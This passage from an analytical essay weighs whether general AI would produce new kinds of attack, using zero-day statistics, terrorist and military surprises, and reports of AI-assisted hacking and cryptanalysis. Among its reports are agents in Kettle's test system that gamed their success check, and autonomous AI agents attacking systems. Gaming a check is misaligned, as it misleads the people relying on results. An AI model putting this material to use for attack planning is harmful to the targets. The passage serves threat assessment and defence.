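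The figures for 2026 fit this explanation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers both zero-days and flaws that attackers exploit after a fix is public. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that the combined total rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, although they reached 22 in August. Exploitation of flaws with a published fix therefore nearly tripled, from about 2.5 to 7 a month. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, quotes Google's researchers, who attribute the increase to faster use of dangerous flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The researchers suspect that attackers find it easier to have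 AI study published fixes than to search for unknown flaws. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a case from the autumn in which attackers' software turned fixes into exploits without human help.

Looking at what attackers do when old methods stop working would help to decide between the two explanations. Browsers are the best case, because their makers have spent years hardening them. Charrier and colleagues report that browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. They attribute this partly to the hardening, and also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding. The attackers who still broke out of browser sandboxes in 2025 did so through the operating system or the hardware underneath. Most of them had moved to an easier target, and some had invented something new. NSO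 also moved on from its own invention. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) examines a later attack that also arrived as an image, and reports that the author's first guess, that it reused the approach of FORCEDENTRY, was completely wrong.

Both explanations are probably true, but they apply to different attackers. Ordinary criminals could not build an exploit like FORCEDENTRY, and the few attackers who could seldom need to. The second explanation matters more for the argument about general AI, because it means the measured rate of novel attacks depends on how weak today's defences are. If narrow AI tools repaired most ordinary flaws, well-funded attackers would have a much stronger reason to invent new methods. The share of novel attacks could then rise well above 3%, even if attackers became no more capable.

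### Attacks that nobody detects

These counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and the newest methods are the hardest to notice. Stone asks whether defenders keep seeing the same patterns because those are the ones they know how to detect. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered FORCEDENTRY while examining one Saudi activist's phone (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021, *FORCEDENTRY*). If it had not examined that phone, the 2021 count might have included no novel zero-days.

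The records also have suspicious gaps. Messaging apps are an obvious target for spies, yet between mid-2014 and the end of 2021 Project Zero's list gained only two zero-days in them. It had none that exploited processor flaws, although Spectre had been public for almost four years by then. Either attackers had easier options or nobody could catch them. Charrier and colleagues warn of a similar blind spot in routers and security appliances, most of which cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder.

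If defenders detect novel zero-days less often than familiar ones, the published share of novel attacks is too low. Suppose they detect half of the familiar ones but only a tenth of the novel ones. The 56 familiar cases of 2021 would then represent 112 real ones, and the two novel cases would represent 20. The true share of novel attacks would be 20 in 132, or 15%, more than four times the observed share. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

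### What happens if AI multiplies the attempts?

Even a low rate produces many new attacks if the number of attempts is large enough. The expected number of novel zero-days is the total number multiplied by the share that are novel. The table applies the 2021 share, and the two ends of its 95% interval, to the 2021 total and to totals 10 and 100 times as large:

| Zero-days in a year | Novel, at 1% | Novel, at 3.4% | Novel, at 12% |
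|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.6 | 2 | 7 |
| 580 | 6 | 20 | 70 |
| 5,800 | 58 | 200 | 700 |

In the middle column, a hundredfold increase turns a new method every six months into one roughly every two days, even if no attacker becomes more creative. Growth so far has been much smaller. At the average pace of early 2026, 11 zero-days a month, the same share would give between four and five novel ones a year. The Next Web reports that criminals have already used AI to build an exploit from a logic error that ordinary scanners had missed, so AI is contributing to the total.

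The calculation holds only if the extra attempts are like the old ones, and they may not be. An AI that mainly copies published methods would raise the total number of attempts but lower the share that are novel. If attackers use it on flaws that already have published fixes, as many did in 2026, it may produce no additional zero-days. If attempts rose a hundredfold and the novel share fell to a hundredth of its former level, the number of novel attacks would stay the same. An AI with a talent for research would raise both the total and the novel share.

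The table's figures are also too high if attackers keep finding the same methods. Stone reports that in 2022 separate attackers more often used the same flaw, and researchers more often reported flaws that attackers had also found. Suppose only 50 new methods are within reach and each novel attack uses one of them at random. The expected number of different methods among *k* novel attacks is 50 × (1 − 0.98<sup>*k*</sup>), which gives about 17 for 20 attacks and 49 for 200. The hundredfold increase would use up nearly all the new methods within a year, and defenders could prepare for each one after its first detected use.

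This would not help against an attack whose first use is a catastrophe. Most of what Project Zero would call novel is less serious than that, so the relevant rate must be far lower than 3.4%, and nobody has measured it. If one zero-day in 10,000 were this serious, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 0.6% with 58 zero-days and 44% with 5,800. Defenders can also multiply their own attempts, but this helps only if they find the method first and can repair the systems that depend on the broken assumption. Nine years after the Rowhammer paper, they had still not fully repaired the systems vulnerable to it.

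## How often have terrorists and armies used a new kind of attack?

Attacks on computers seldom kill anyone, so Google's counts of zero-days are little help in judging whether new attacks are more severe than familiar ones. Terrorism and war provide better evidence. Researchers have recorded the methods and casualties of more than 200,000 terrorist attacks since 1970, and historians have studied the famous military surprises in detail. Some terrorists and armies also combined weapons with transport, trade and deception, much as a general AI might combine fields.

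### What counts as innovation in terrorism

The political scientist Martha Crenshaw divides terrorist innovation into three types. Strategic innovation means adopting a new goal and a new kind of operation to reach it. Al-Qaeda did this when it moved from helping insurgencies against governments in the Muslim world to attacking Western countries. Tactical innovation means adopting new weapons, techniques or targets to pursue the same goal, as the Irish Republican Army (IRA) did when it took its campaign to the British mainland. Organisational innovation means changing how a group is structured or finds recruits, for example by replacing a hierarchy with small cells.

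The argument for general AI mostly concerns tactical innovation, because defensive tools are built around methods. But a strategic change can also defeat a defence. A guard who expects attackers to want money may take precautions that fail against someone who wants something else, even if that person uses an old method.

Other scholars have stressed how little terrorists innovate. Crenshaw reviews their work in a paper in *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez 2010), the report of a workshop for the US Defense Department. Bruce Hoffman wrote in 1993 that terrorist groups were radical in politics but conservative in operations. Ariel Merari argued in 1999 that terrorism had hardly changed in 25 years, mainly because the need for secrecy makes organisations rigid. Adam Dolnik examined 50 years of attacks for a 2007 book and found that "very few incidents strike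 the observer as creative in any way".

Crenshaw replies that innovation looks rare partly because people refuse to count gradual adaptation and the recombination of older methods. She agrees that strategic innovation is exceptional. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how different a method must be to count as new, as it was with catalogues of computer attacks. Neither side thinks that terrorists often invent a method from nothing. *Terrorist Innovation* (2016), a book chapter on the same question, says the technologies terrorists use are never completely new.

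### Seven innovative attacks

The 2010 workshop brought together experts on seven attacks or campaigns that the organisers considered innovative. For almost every case, two experts independently examined what had led to the innovation and whether anyone could have predicted it.

| Case | What was new | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner hijackings by the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, 1968–70 | Hijacking as a way to win the world's attention for the Palestinian cause | Non-political hijackings in Latin America |
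| Assassination of Spain's prime minister by the Basque group ETA, 1973 | ETA's first attack outside the Basque region, and its first on so senior a target | A prison escape that suggested the approach |
| The IRA's attempt to kill Margaret Thatcher, 1984 | Preparations that were complete long before security measures began | Earlier IRA bombings and attempts on senior figures |
| Attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | Use of a chemical warfare agent by terrorists | At least 20 earlier attacks with chemical or biological agents |
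| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | The bomb's design, or the way its movement exploited new grievances (the two experts disagreed) | A 1983 plan against the same building, and a novel with a similar plot |
| Al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, 2001 | Hijackers who meant to die and to use the aircraft as weapons | Hijackings and suicide bombings |
| London bombings, 2005 | Al-Qaeda's use of British citizens to attack Britain | Suicide bombings since the early 1980s, two of them by British nationals in Israel |

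Every case has an entry in the right-hand column. The experts concluded that terrorists usually innovate by gradually combining earlier innovations, often to get around an obstacle such as a new security measure. In all but one case, the group was large and wealthy.

The experts were pessimistic about predicting such attacks, because older innovations can combine in seemingly endless ways. This supports the claim that a threat model will miss some combinations. But they also thought that good police work could have exposed several of the plots without anyone predicting the method. ETA kept about 30 people in Madrid for months, and some of them left weapons in bars. Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours complained to the police about strange smells.

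The workshop's cases cannot show how common innovation is, because the organisers chose them for being innovative. The cases also included no plots that failed early, so nobody can tell whether the features these groups shared, such as a determined leader, are just as common among groups that tried to innovate and failed.

### How common are new methods?

The largest public record is the Global Terrorism Database, which a research consortium called START maintains at the University of Maryland. It contained 209,706 incidents from 1970 to 2020, according to Alruqi (2026) in *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*.

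Terrorists mostly use a few old methods. Jensen (2014), in *Infographic*, reports that between 1970 and 2013 bombing was the most common method in 136 of the 201 countries and territories that had experienced terrorism. Armed assault, mostly with guns, blades or fire, was the most common in another 47, so one of these two methods led in 91% of them. In the United States, terrorists killed 286 people between 2015 and 2019, and 95% of the victims died in attacks involving firearms, according to START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020).

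Even groups with very ambitious goals mostly choose among familiar weapons. *Do the Means Match the Ends?* (Talibova and Wayne, 2017) compares groups that wanted limited concessions with groups that wanted to overthrow a government, found a state or build an empire. Its "sensational" category includes explosives and incendiary weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Groups with the larger goals used sensational weapons in 56% of their attacks, compared with 49% for the others. Because the category includes ordinary bombs, the difference is mainly evidence about which groups prefer bombs to guns.

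*Predicting Novel Terrorism* (Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the best estimate of how often terrorist attacks are novel. It counts an attack as novel if no earlier attack since 1970 had the same combination of weapon type, attack type, target type and country. By this test, 3,111 of the 93,110 attacks between 2005 and 2016 were novel, or 3.3%. The similarity to Project Zero's 3.4% for the zero-days of 2021 is a coincidence, because the two tests of novelty have little in common.

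The test used by Lampe and colleagues can both overcount and undercount new kinds of attack. It treats each country separately, so the first arson attack on a newspaper office in a small country would be novel even if the same thing had happened in 50 others. On the five-level scale, that is only the same method with a new target. The test also uses broad categories. The database has 13 weapon types, 9 attack types and 22 target types, which gives 2,574 possible combinations for each country. An inventive bombing would not count if someone had already bombed that type of target in the same country.

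The first error is probably much larger than the second, because old methods spread to new countries far more often than anyone invents a new one. If so, the share of attacks that broke an assumption behind all of a target's defences must be well below 3.3%. Lampe and colleagues also found a steep rise in novel attacks from 2013. Part of that rise may come from better records, because START changed its data collection in 2012 and, as Jensen notes, made it more comprehensive.

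Another approach is to have people judge each attack. In the two-part study *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks*, Logan, Ligon and Derrick (2019) did this for a large sample of attacks, using methods from creativity research. They separated three dimensions of innovation (novelty, relevance and elegance), each related to different features of an attack. According to Lampe and colleagues, novelty depended more on how an attack was carried out than on who the target was. Attacks with explosives also tended to score higher, partly because most explosives take expertise and coordination to use. Since bombing is the most common method in the world, a high score probably reflects sophistication as much as originality.

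### Did novel attacks kill more people?

Most terrorist attacks kill few people. In 2025, terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks, or about two per attack, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *2026 Global Terrorism Index Briefing* (2026). The argument about general AI depends on new attacks that are much worse than this.

Lampe and colleagues compared novel attacks by known groups with routine attacks of the same type, on the same type of target, in the same region and year. The novel attacks killed 55% more people (95% confidence interval 15% to 107%) and wounded 78% more (30% to 146%). The researchers did not adjust for the weapon used, so deadlier weapons may account for part of the difference.

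Without these adjustments, the correlation between novelty and deaths rounds to zero, which means that novel attacks and other attacks differed on average by less than 0.4 deaths per attack. Novel attacks made up 4% of attacks by known groups, so they must also have caused about 4% of the deaths. The results with and without the adjustments can both be true if novel attacks happened more often in settings where terrorists usually kill few people, such as countries with little earlier terrorism.

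Even the adjusted increase of 55% is modest, because the average attack by a known group killed 3.7 people, so it would mean about two more deaths. But averages are a poor guide here, because a single catastrophe can kill more people than thousands of ordinary attacks. When Rasmussen and Hafez searched the database in 2009, they found 111 entries with more than 101 deaths and only two with more than 1,000. The two were the attack of September 2001 and a massacre in the Rwandan conflict, which Rasmussen and Hafez regard as genocide and not as terrorism.

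Many of the most severe attacks used old methods. Suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka on Easter Sunday 2019, and Alruqi finds that most of the deadliest attacks with blades took place during the Rwandan genocide and the Algerian civil war. New methods have also done less harm than their users intended. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill thousands in Tokyo and killed about a dozen. In half a century of records, only the 2001 attacks clearly broke an assumption defenders had relied on and killed more than a thousand people. Such attacks are therefore possible, but a single case gives almost no information about how often to expect another.

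### The attacks of September 2001

Nineteen members of Al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners on 11 September 2001. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

Palestinian groups had hijacked airliners for political ends since 1968, and suicide bombing was about 20 years old by 2001. Islamist militants had tried to destroy the World Trade Center in 1993, and al-Qaeda had carried out simultaneous suicide attacks on two American embassies in 1998. The September 11 attacks were the first to combine these elements successfully, but the 9/11 Commission, which investigated for the US government and reported in 2004, listed several people who had already thought of doing so. French authorities suspected that hijackers who seized an airliner in Algiers in 1994 meant to crash it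 in Paris. In 1995, a suspect in the Philippines told police about an idea to fly a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. American air defence planners had run exercises in which hijacked aircraft were used as weapons, although they imagined the planes coming from abroad.

Defenders were wrong about what hijackers wanted. Rasmussen and Hafez explain that security specialists expected hijackers to take hostages and negotiate. Airlines therefore screened passengers for guns, bombs and other things that would help someone hold hostages for a long time. The Commission found that in 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had considered a suicide hijacking by Al-Qaeda but judged it unlikely, because it would give the group no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

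On the scale of novelty, the attack recombined two known methods, but it was also a new kind of attack for airliners whose defences all relied on the assumption that hijackers would want to negotiate. Passengers on the fourth plane abandoned that assumption when they learned by telephone what had happened to the others, and they attacked their hijackers 71 minutes after the first plane hit New York.

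The phrase "failure of imagination" comes from the Commission's report, which concluded that American agencies had not really tried their methods for guarding against surprise attack on suicide hijacking. People often take the phrase to mean that nobody had thought of the attack. The methods, developed after Pearl Harbor, involved four tasks: working out how an attack might be launched, identifying signs that someone was preparing one, collecting intelligence on those signs, and putting defences in place against the most dangerous possibilities. The Commission wanted agencies to make imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, part of their work. It also named failures of policy, capabilities and management, which more imagination would not have fixed.

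### Pearl Harbor and Taranto

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 Americans. Britain had shown that such an attack could work when 21 old-fashioned biplanes from a single carrier disabled three Italian battleships in the harbour of Taranto in November 1940. The Japanese attack was new in its scale, with about 350 aircraft, and in the distance that a whole carrier force crossed undetected.

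Americans had foreseen the attack on Pearl Harbor in some detail. The US Navy rehearsed a carrier raid on the base in 1932. In January 1941, Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, wrote that a war with Japan might easily begin with a surprise attack there. He listed bombs and torpedoes from aircraft as the main dangers and cited Taranto as one reason for his concern. Two months later, the commanders of the air forces in Hawaii wrote that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack was a dawn raid by carrier aircraft.

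The navy nevertheless relied on the harbour's shallow water to protect its ships from torpedoes. In February 1941, the navy's leadership advised that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed about 75 feet of water, far more than Pearl Harbor had, so protective nets seemed unnecessary. It weakened this advice in June, after learning that torpedoes could work in shallower water, but the fleet still had no nets in December. The base also had too few patrol aircraft to search in every direction each day, and the army commander was more worried about sabotage than about an air attack. Most officers expected Japan to strike first in South-East Asia, which it also attacked.

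Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) offers another explanation. She argues that the warnings are easy to pick out now because we know what happened, but in 1941 they were mixed with far more reports that pointed elsewhere, which she calls noise. Imagining more kinds of attack would not have helped much with this problem, because each additional scenario makes more reports seem relevant.

### The pagers and the trucks

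In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same time. Two-way radios exploded the next day. Israel had sabotaged the devices before Hezbollah received them. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000.

Hezbollah's members had switched to pagers because Israel could locate them through their mobile phones. They assumed that a simple device from an apparently ordinary supplier was safer. Israel had killed a Hamas bomb-maker with a sabotaged mobile phone in 1996, so the basic idea was almost 30 years old. The scale was new, and so was the use of international trade to get an enemy to buy the weapons and distribute them to its own members. Human planners devised this cross-domain attack, which combined espionage, engineering and commerce.

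Reuters reported in October 2024 that Hezbollah had screened the pagers for explosives and found nothing suspicious. If that is right, somebody had imagined roughly this attack and checked for it, but the check missed the explosives. Hezbollah's other precautions dealt with surveillance, the threat it knew best.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airbases with 117 small drones. It had smuggled the drones deep into Russia and launched them from trucks. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. The aircraft included bombers that Russia had used to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

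None of the components was new. Islamic State had used small drones carrying explosives by the mid-2010s (Kfir 2020, *Counterterrorism and Terrorist Innovation*). Raiding parties have destroyed parked aircraft since the Second World War. In 2023, Ukraine's head of military intelligence said that drones that hit an airbase in western Russia had taken off from inside the country. Russian military commentators had long complained that valuable aircraft were parked in the open.

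Russia had responded to earlier strikes partly by moving bombers to distant bases. This was a reasonable defence on the assumption that drones had to fly from Ukraine, but Ukraine launched them from near the bases instead. Shelters large enough for heavy bombers would have taken years to build.

### Unimagined or unprepared?

In each of these four cases, somebody had thought of the general type of attack beforehand, but the defenders lacked a defence that matched it, for different reasons. Aviation analysts dismissed suicide hijacking because they were mistaken about hijackers' motives. The US Navy relied on a belief about torpedoes even after it had reason to doubt that belief. Hezbollah's check was inadequate, and Russia defended against the previous version of the attack.

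Defending against an attack that nobody has imagined requires either a wider search for possibilities or protection that does not depend on a list of expected attacks. When people have imagined an attack but not prepared for it, defenders need a way to choose among hundreds of warnings and someone with the authority and money to act on one. The argument for general AI mainly concerns unimagined attacks. But these cases suggest that severe surprises have more often come from poor preparation, which an AI that merely produced more scenarios would not fix.

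A general AI could still help defenders prepare. The analysts in 1999 considered the right scenario but rejected it for a bad reason. A capable system might have flagged their assumption that Al-Qaeda would want to negotiate, but so might a human critic who knew about the group's suicide bombings. The analysts lacked knowledge of terrorist motives, which a tool for spotting weapons in luggage would not have given them.

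Whether an attack seems to have been foreseen also depends on how closely the prediction has to match it. By 2024 people had long worried that someone might tamper with their equipment, but nobody outside Israel is known to have predicted thousands of exploding pagers. It is most useful to count only warnings that were specific enough to change a defence. The general worry about tampering probably wasn't, but Knox's letter was, because he named the target, the enemy and the weapons.

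### What the historical record leaves out

Hindsight makes almost any attack look foreseen. After a disaster, investigators search for earlier warnings and find some, but nobody searches as hard for warnings of attacks that never came. If planners had written 1,000 scenarios and one had come true, that one would look prophetic, even though they could not have acted on all 1,000. The four cases above are also among the most heavily investigated surprises in history, so their precedents are unusually well known.

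Failed innovations create the opposite problem, because a group that spends a year on a new weapon and gives up may leave no trace. The Global Terrorism Database excludes plots that never reached the stage of an attempt. Lampe and colleagues found that novel attacks succeeded as often as routine ones, but their data could not include ideas that failed during preparation. *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks* (Logan, Damadzic and colleagues, 2021) found that constraints inside a group encourage it to try novel tactics, and that constraints of all kinds can also make attacks fail. Groups therefore try to innovate more often than they carry out novel attacks, perhaps much more often.

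The record also covers only human attackers, for whom innovation is difficult and risky. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *The Diversification of Militant Violence* (2016), new tactics distract groups from what they already do well and lead to failed missions and the death or capture of members. Groups therefore diversify mainly under pressure from governments or rivals. A group in hiding also cannot easily test ideas or consult experts. Aum Shinrikyo had about a billion dollars and its own scientists, and still fell far short of its aim.

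An AI would not face all of these obstacles. It cannot go to prison, it can bring expertise in many fields to a single plan, and it can reject bad ideas without risking anyone's life. But a physical attack would still require materials, access and usually people, any of which could expose the plan. The historical rate is a better guide to the near future if the main obstacle has been meeting these physical requirements rather than a lack of expertise.

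Fear of failure may be the main reason groups avoid new kinds of attack. According to an editor's note to Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay*, many groups avoid new methods because they might fail, although innovation can be very effective against defences designed for familiar attacks. Suppose a familiar attack succeeds 60% of the time, while a novel one would do three times the damage but succeeds only 20% of the time. The expected damage is the same, so a cautious group has no reason to innovate. If an AI's help doubled the novel attack's chance of success to 40%, its expected damage would be twice that of the familiar attack. It would remain higher even if the same AI made the familiar attack certain to succeed. With these invented numbers, attackers would innovate more often without having any new ideas, because ideas they had set aside would become worth trying.

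## Have AI systems produced new kinds of attack so far?

AI systems that can help with a serious attack have existed for only a few years, so their record is far shorter than that of terrorists or armies. Some of the evidence comes from companies that run AI models. They can see what their customers, including criminals and spies, ask for, and some publish the misuse they find. Security researchers have also deliberately tried to get new attacks out of capable models. Their work better tests what the models can do, because criminals rarely need anything new.

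### What banned users did with Claude

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account had done, identifies the techniques and matches them to ATT&CK. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted existing categories.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds (560) had Claude work on malware, while only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. During the year, use shifted towards work inside networks. The share of accounts the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, although they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

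The range of techniques an attacker uses is now a poor guide to skill and funding, though a wide range once suggested a skilled and well-funded group. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in risk.

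The most dangerous actor in the study, with the maximum risk score of 100, ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model run commands, interpret the results and choose what to do next. The model needed people only at a few key moments.

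### Why every observation found a category

The perfect fit is weak evidence that AI has produced nothing new, because the method could hardly have given a different result. Guru and colleagues chose these 832 accounts from a larger set of banned ones because they had enough detail to map. They then broke each account's activity into the units that ATT&CK uses, which left out any behaviour that does not come in those units, such as the way an attacker orders the steps.

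Broad categories also hide novelty. The most common category in the data, with 574 accounts, is developing capabilities. It covers both programs copied from the internet and programs that work in a way nobody has seen before. Sorting activity into such categories can show which familiar activities AI helps with, but finding an invention would require comparing the programs themselves with earlier ones.

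Guru and colleagues also argue that ATT&CK leaves out what made the worst actors dangerous. The framework has no identifier for an AI that links the stages of an attack, changes its plan in real time or acts without human intervention. They propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE.

AI systems can now link the steps of an attack autonomously, which is new, but this mainly changes who does the work. The victim still has to defend against the same steps. In Crenshaw's terms, this is closer to organisational innovation than to tactical innovation. It would be a new kind of attack only for a target whose defences all assume that intruders work at human speed, such as a company that relies on its staff to read alerts the next morning. Autonomous attacks are no longer confined to one campaign. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking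 systems without any input from humans*, reports that AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a technology company, without human guidance in the summer of 2026.

### A zero-day that scanners would miss

Google's threat analysts reported in February 2026 that they had seen no fundamentally new attacks from people using AI. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims. Google found the exploit first and worked with the maker of the vulnerable software, and this may have prevented the attack.

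The evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial. The exploit's code was full of explanatory comments like those in a tutorial, and it included an invented severity score. Google is highly confident that the criminals used an AI model, but does not think they used its own model, Gemini.

The flaw let an intruder who had a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login to a tool for managing computers. The developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the program. Automated scanners mostly look for crashes and for input that reaches a dangerous place, and this program showed neither. A language model can compare what the code does with what its developer evidently intended. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations.

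The May report does not contradict the February finding, because programmers have made the mistake of trusting the wrong things for decades, and only the way of finding it was new. The report does give some support to the premise that narrow tools cover only what their builders anticipated, since the builders designed the scanners to detect particular symptoms and this flaw had none of them. But the gap is easy to describe, and a defender could fill it with a tool that only reads code for contradictions of this sort. That tool might use a general model, but it would not need to plan across other fields.

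The same report describes malicious programs that query a language model while they run. One, on Android phones, sends the model a description of what is on the screen and receives the next action to take. Others have a model rewrite their code so that detectors looking for known fragments fail to recognise them. These programs exploit the assumption that malicious software stays as its author wrote it. Viruses were already altering their own code by the early 1990s, so any detector that still relies on this assumption was weak before language models existed.

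### A system built to invent attacks

Unlike these attackers, James Kettle, who runs the annual prize for web attacks, set out to invent a new method. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026), presented at the Black Hat security conference, describes an autonomous system called the HTTP Terminator that proposes new attack techniques and tries them on live websites. Kettle tested it only on sites whose owners invite outsiders to look for flaws.

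Kettle limited the system to HTTP desync attacks, a class he had studied for four years, so that he would recognise an old idea if the system presented it as new. Large websites often send many visitors' requests over one shared connection to the computers behind the site, on the assumption that the requests stay separate. These attacks break that separation, so one visitor can receive a reply meant for another. Kettle treated an idea as only a lead until it worked on somebody else's live website, and he took success against several different server programs as a sign of a significant discovery.

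The system works in four stages that copy Kettle's own method:

1. It proposes ideas. A language model reads a fragment of one to three sentences from a technical specification and suggests between one and five possible attacks.
2. It tests each idea automatically and records which websites are vulnerable.
3. It tries to turn each weakness into a demonstration of real harm.
4. It uses each success as the starting point for further ideas.

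According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), the system split 138 specifications into 15,000 fragments, produced 30,000 different candidate attacks and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems, including some that belonged to governments and banks. The most productive idea came from a line in a specification that Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to, and it exposed more than 200 websites running several different server programs. On the podcast Risky Business, he discussed methods the system produced that had not occurred to him.

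The models managed this despite what Kettle calls a "terrible" grasp of these attacks. He reports that even the strongest made beginners' mistakes. When simply asked for new techniques, they mostly returned old ones, some apparently straight from his own publications. The system succeeded because it had thousands of different starting points and a reliable test. Given enough time, it also combines its ideas at random, and could try more than a billion combinations on each website.

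The test matters most for the question of novelty because it can detect types of attack that Kettle does not know. It checks whether one visitor's request has changed the reply to another's, without looking for a particular change or a known method of attack. When agents had to prove that an attack had worked, some found ways to pass the check without succeeding. Kettle stopped this by leaving the verdict to fixed code that the agents could not change.

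### Could a model rediscover an unpublished technique?

Kettle also ran a smaller experiment that measured invention more directly. He had devised an unpublished way to detect whether a server alters the input it receives. He asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time how to detect this, and none found his method. When he narrowed the question and ruled out an obvious answer, they found it 5% of the time.

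He had found the method by adapting an older trick of his own, so he next gave the models that trick as inspiration. Their success rate fell back to zero because they fixed on a superficial feature of the trick and missed the general idea. Shortly before publication, he repeated the experiment with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same hint raised the success rate to 30%.

This tests whether a system can transfer an idea from one problem to another, which general AI should do well according to the argument for it. The improvement from 0% to 30% is striking, but the test covers only one technique, and both problems are in web security. Even the earlier 5% success rate would be enough for an attacker who could check the answers with little effort, since 100 independent attempts at that rate have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success.

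Kettle concludes that fully autonomous research is real but works better when a person helps at the stage where one discovery leads to the next. His most original result, a class of flaw he calls Shared-Parser Confusion, came from working with the system at that stage. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, explains that Kettle contributed by recognising which unusual results deserved more attention. Kettle also describes some discoveries as entirely beyond the reach of AI. He is judging his own system, but his expertise makes him less likely to mistake an old technique for a new one.

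### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it studied with outside organisations through Project Glasswing before any wider release. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at, including several widely used encryption libraries. The flaws in those libraries were programmers' mistakes in applying sound algorithms. Such mistakes are an old type of flaw, and finding many more of them is a matter of skill and speed.

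In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had also found weaknesses in encryption algorithms themselves. One of these algorithms is HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that is meant to resist quantum computers. It is a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow a faster attack, but they did not know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid until the model did.

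The expected work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove much of its appeal. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one found a way to use the key idea after another had dismissed it as unworkable.

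The second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

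At first the model would not attempt the AES problem because it judged there was nothing left to find. A researcher had to send several short messages insisting that it look for something worth publishing. Such a model is unlikely to surprise anyone unless a person or another program rejects its first answer. People also did most of the checking. The model found its improvement in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

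In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer judges the two results "very different in quality". Neither affects any system in use. Anthropic nevertheless describes a steep improvement, since language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. It also reports a later attack on a version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, reduced to 13 of its 24 rounds. The attack recovers the key in under an hour on an ordinary computer, whereas the best previous attack on that version was far from practical.

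### RSA and the price of breaking a key

RSA, one of the oldest methods of public-key encryption, is safe only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large one. The size of the large number determines how much computation it takes to break a key. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that in September 2026, people working with AI agents broke the public record for RSA challenge numbers twice in 16 days, raising it from 829 bits to 862 and then to 896. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the second team used idle machines.

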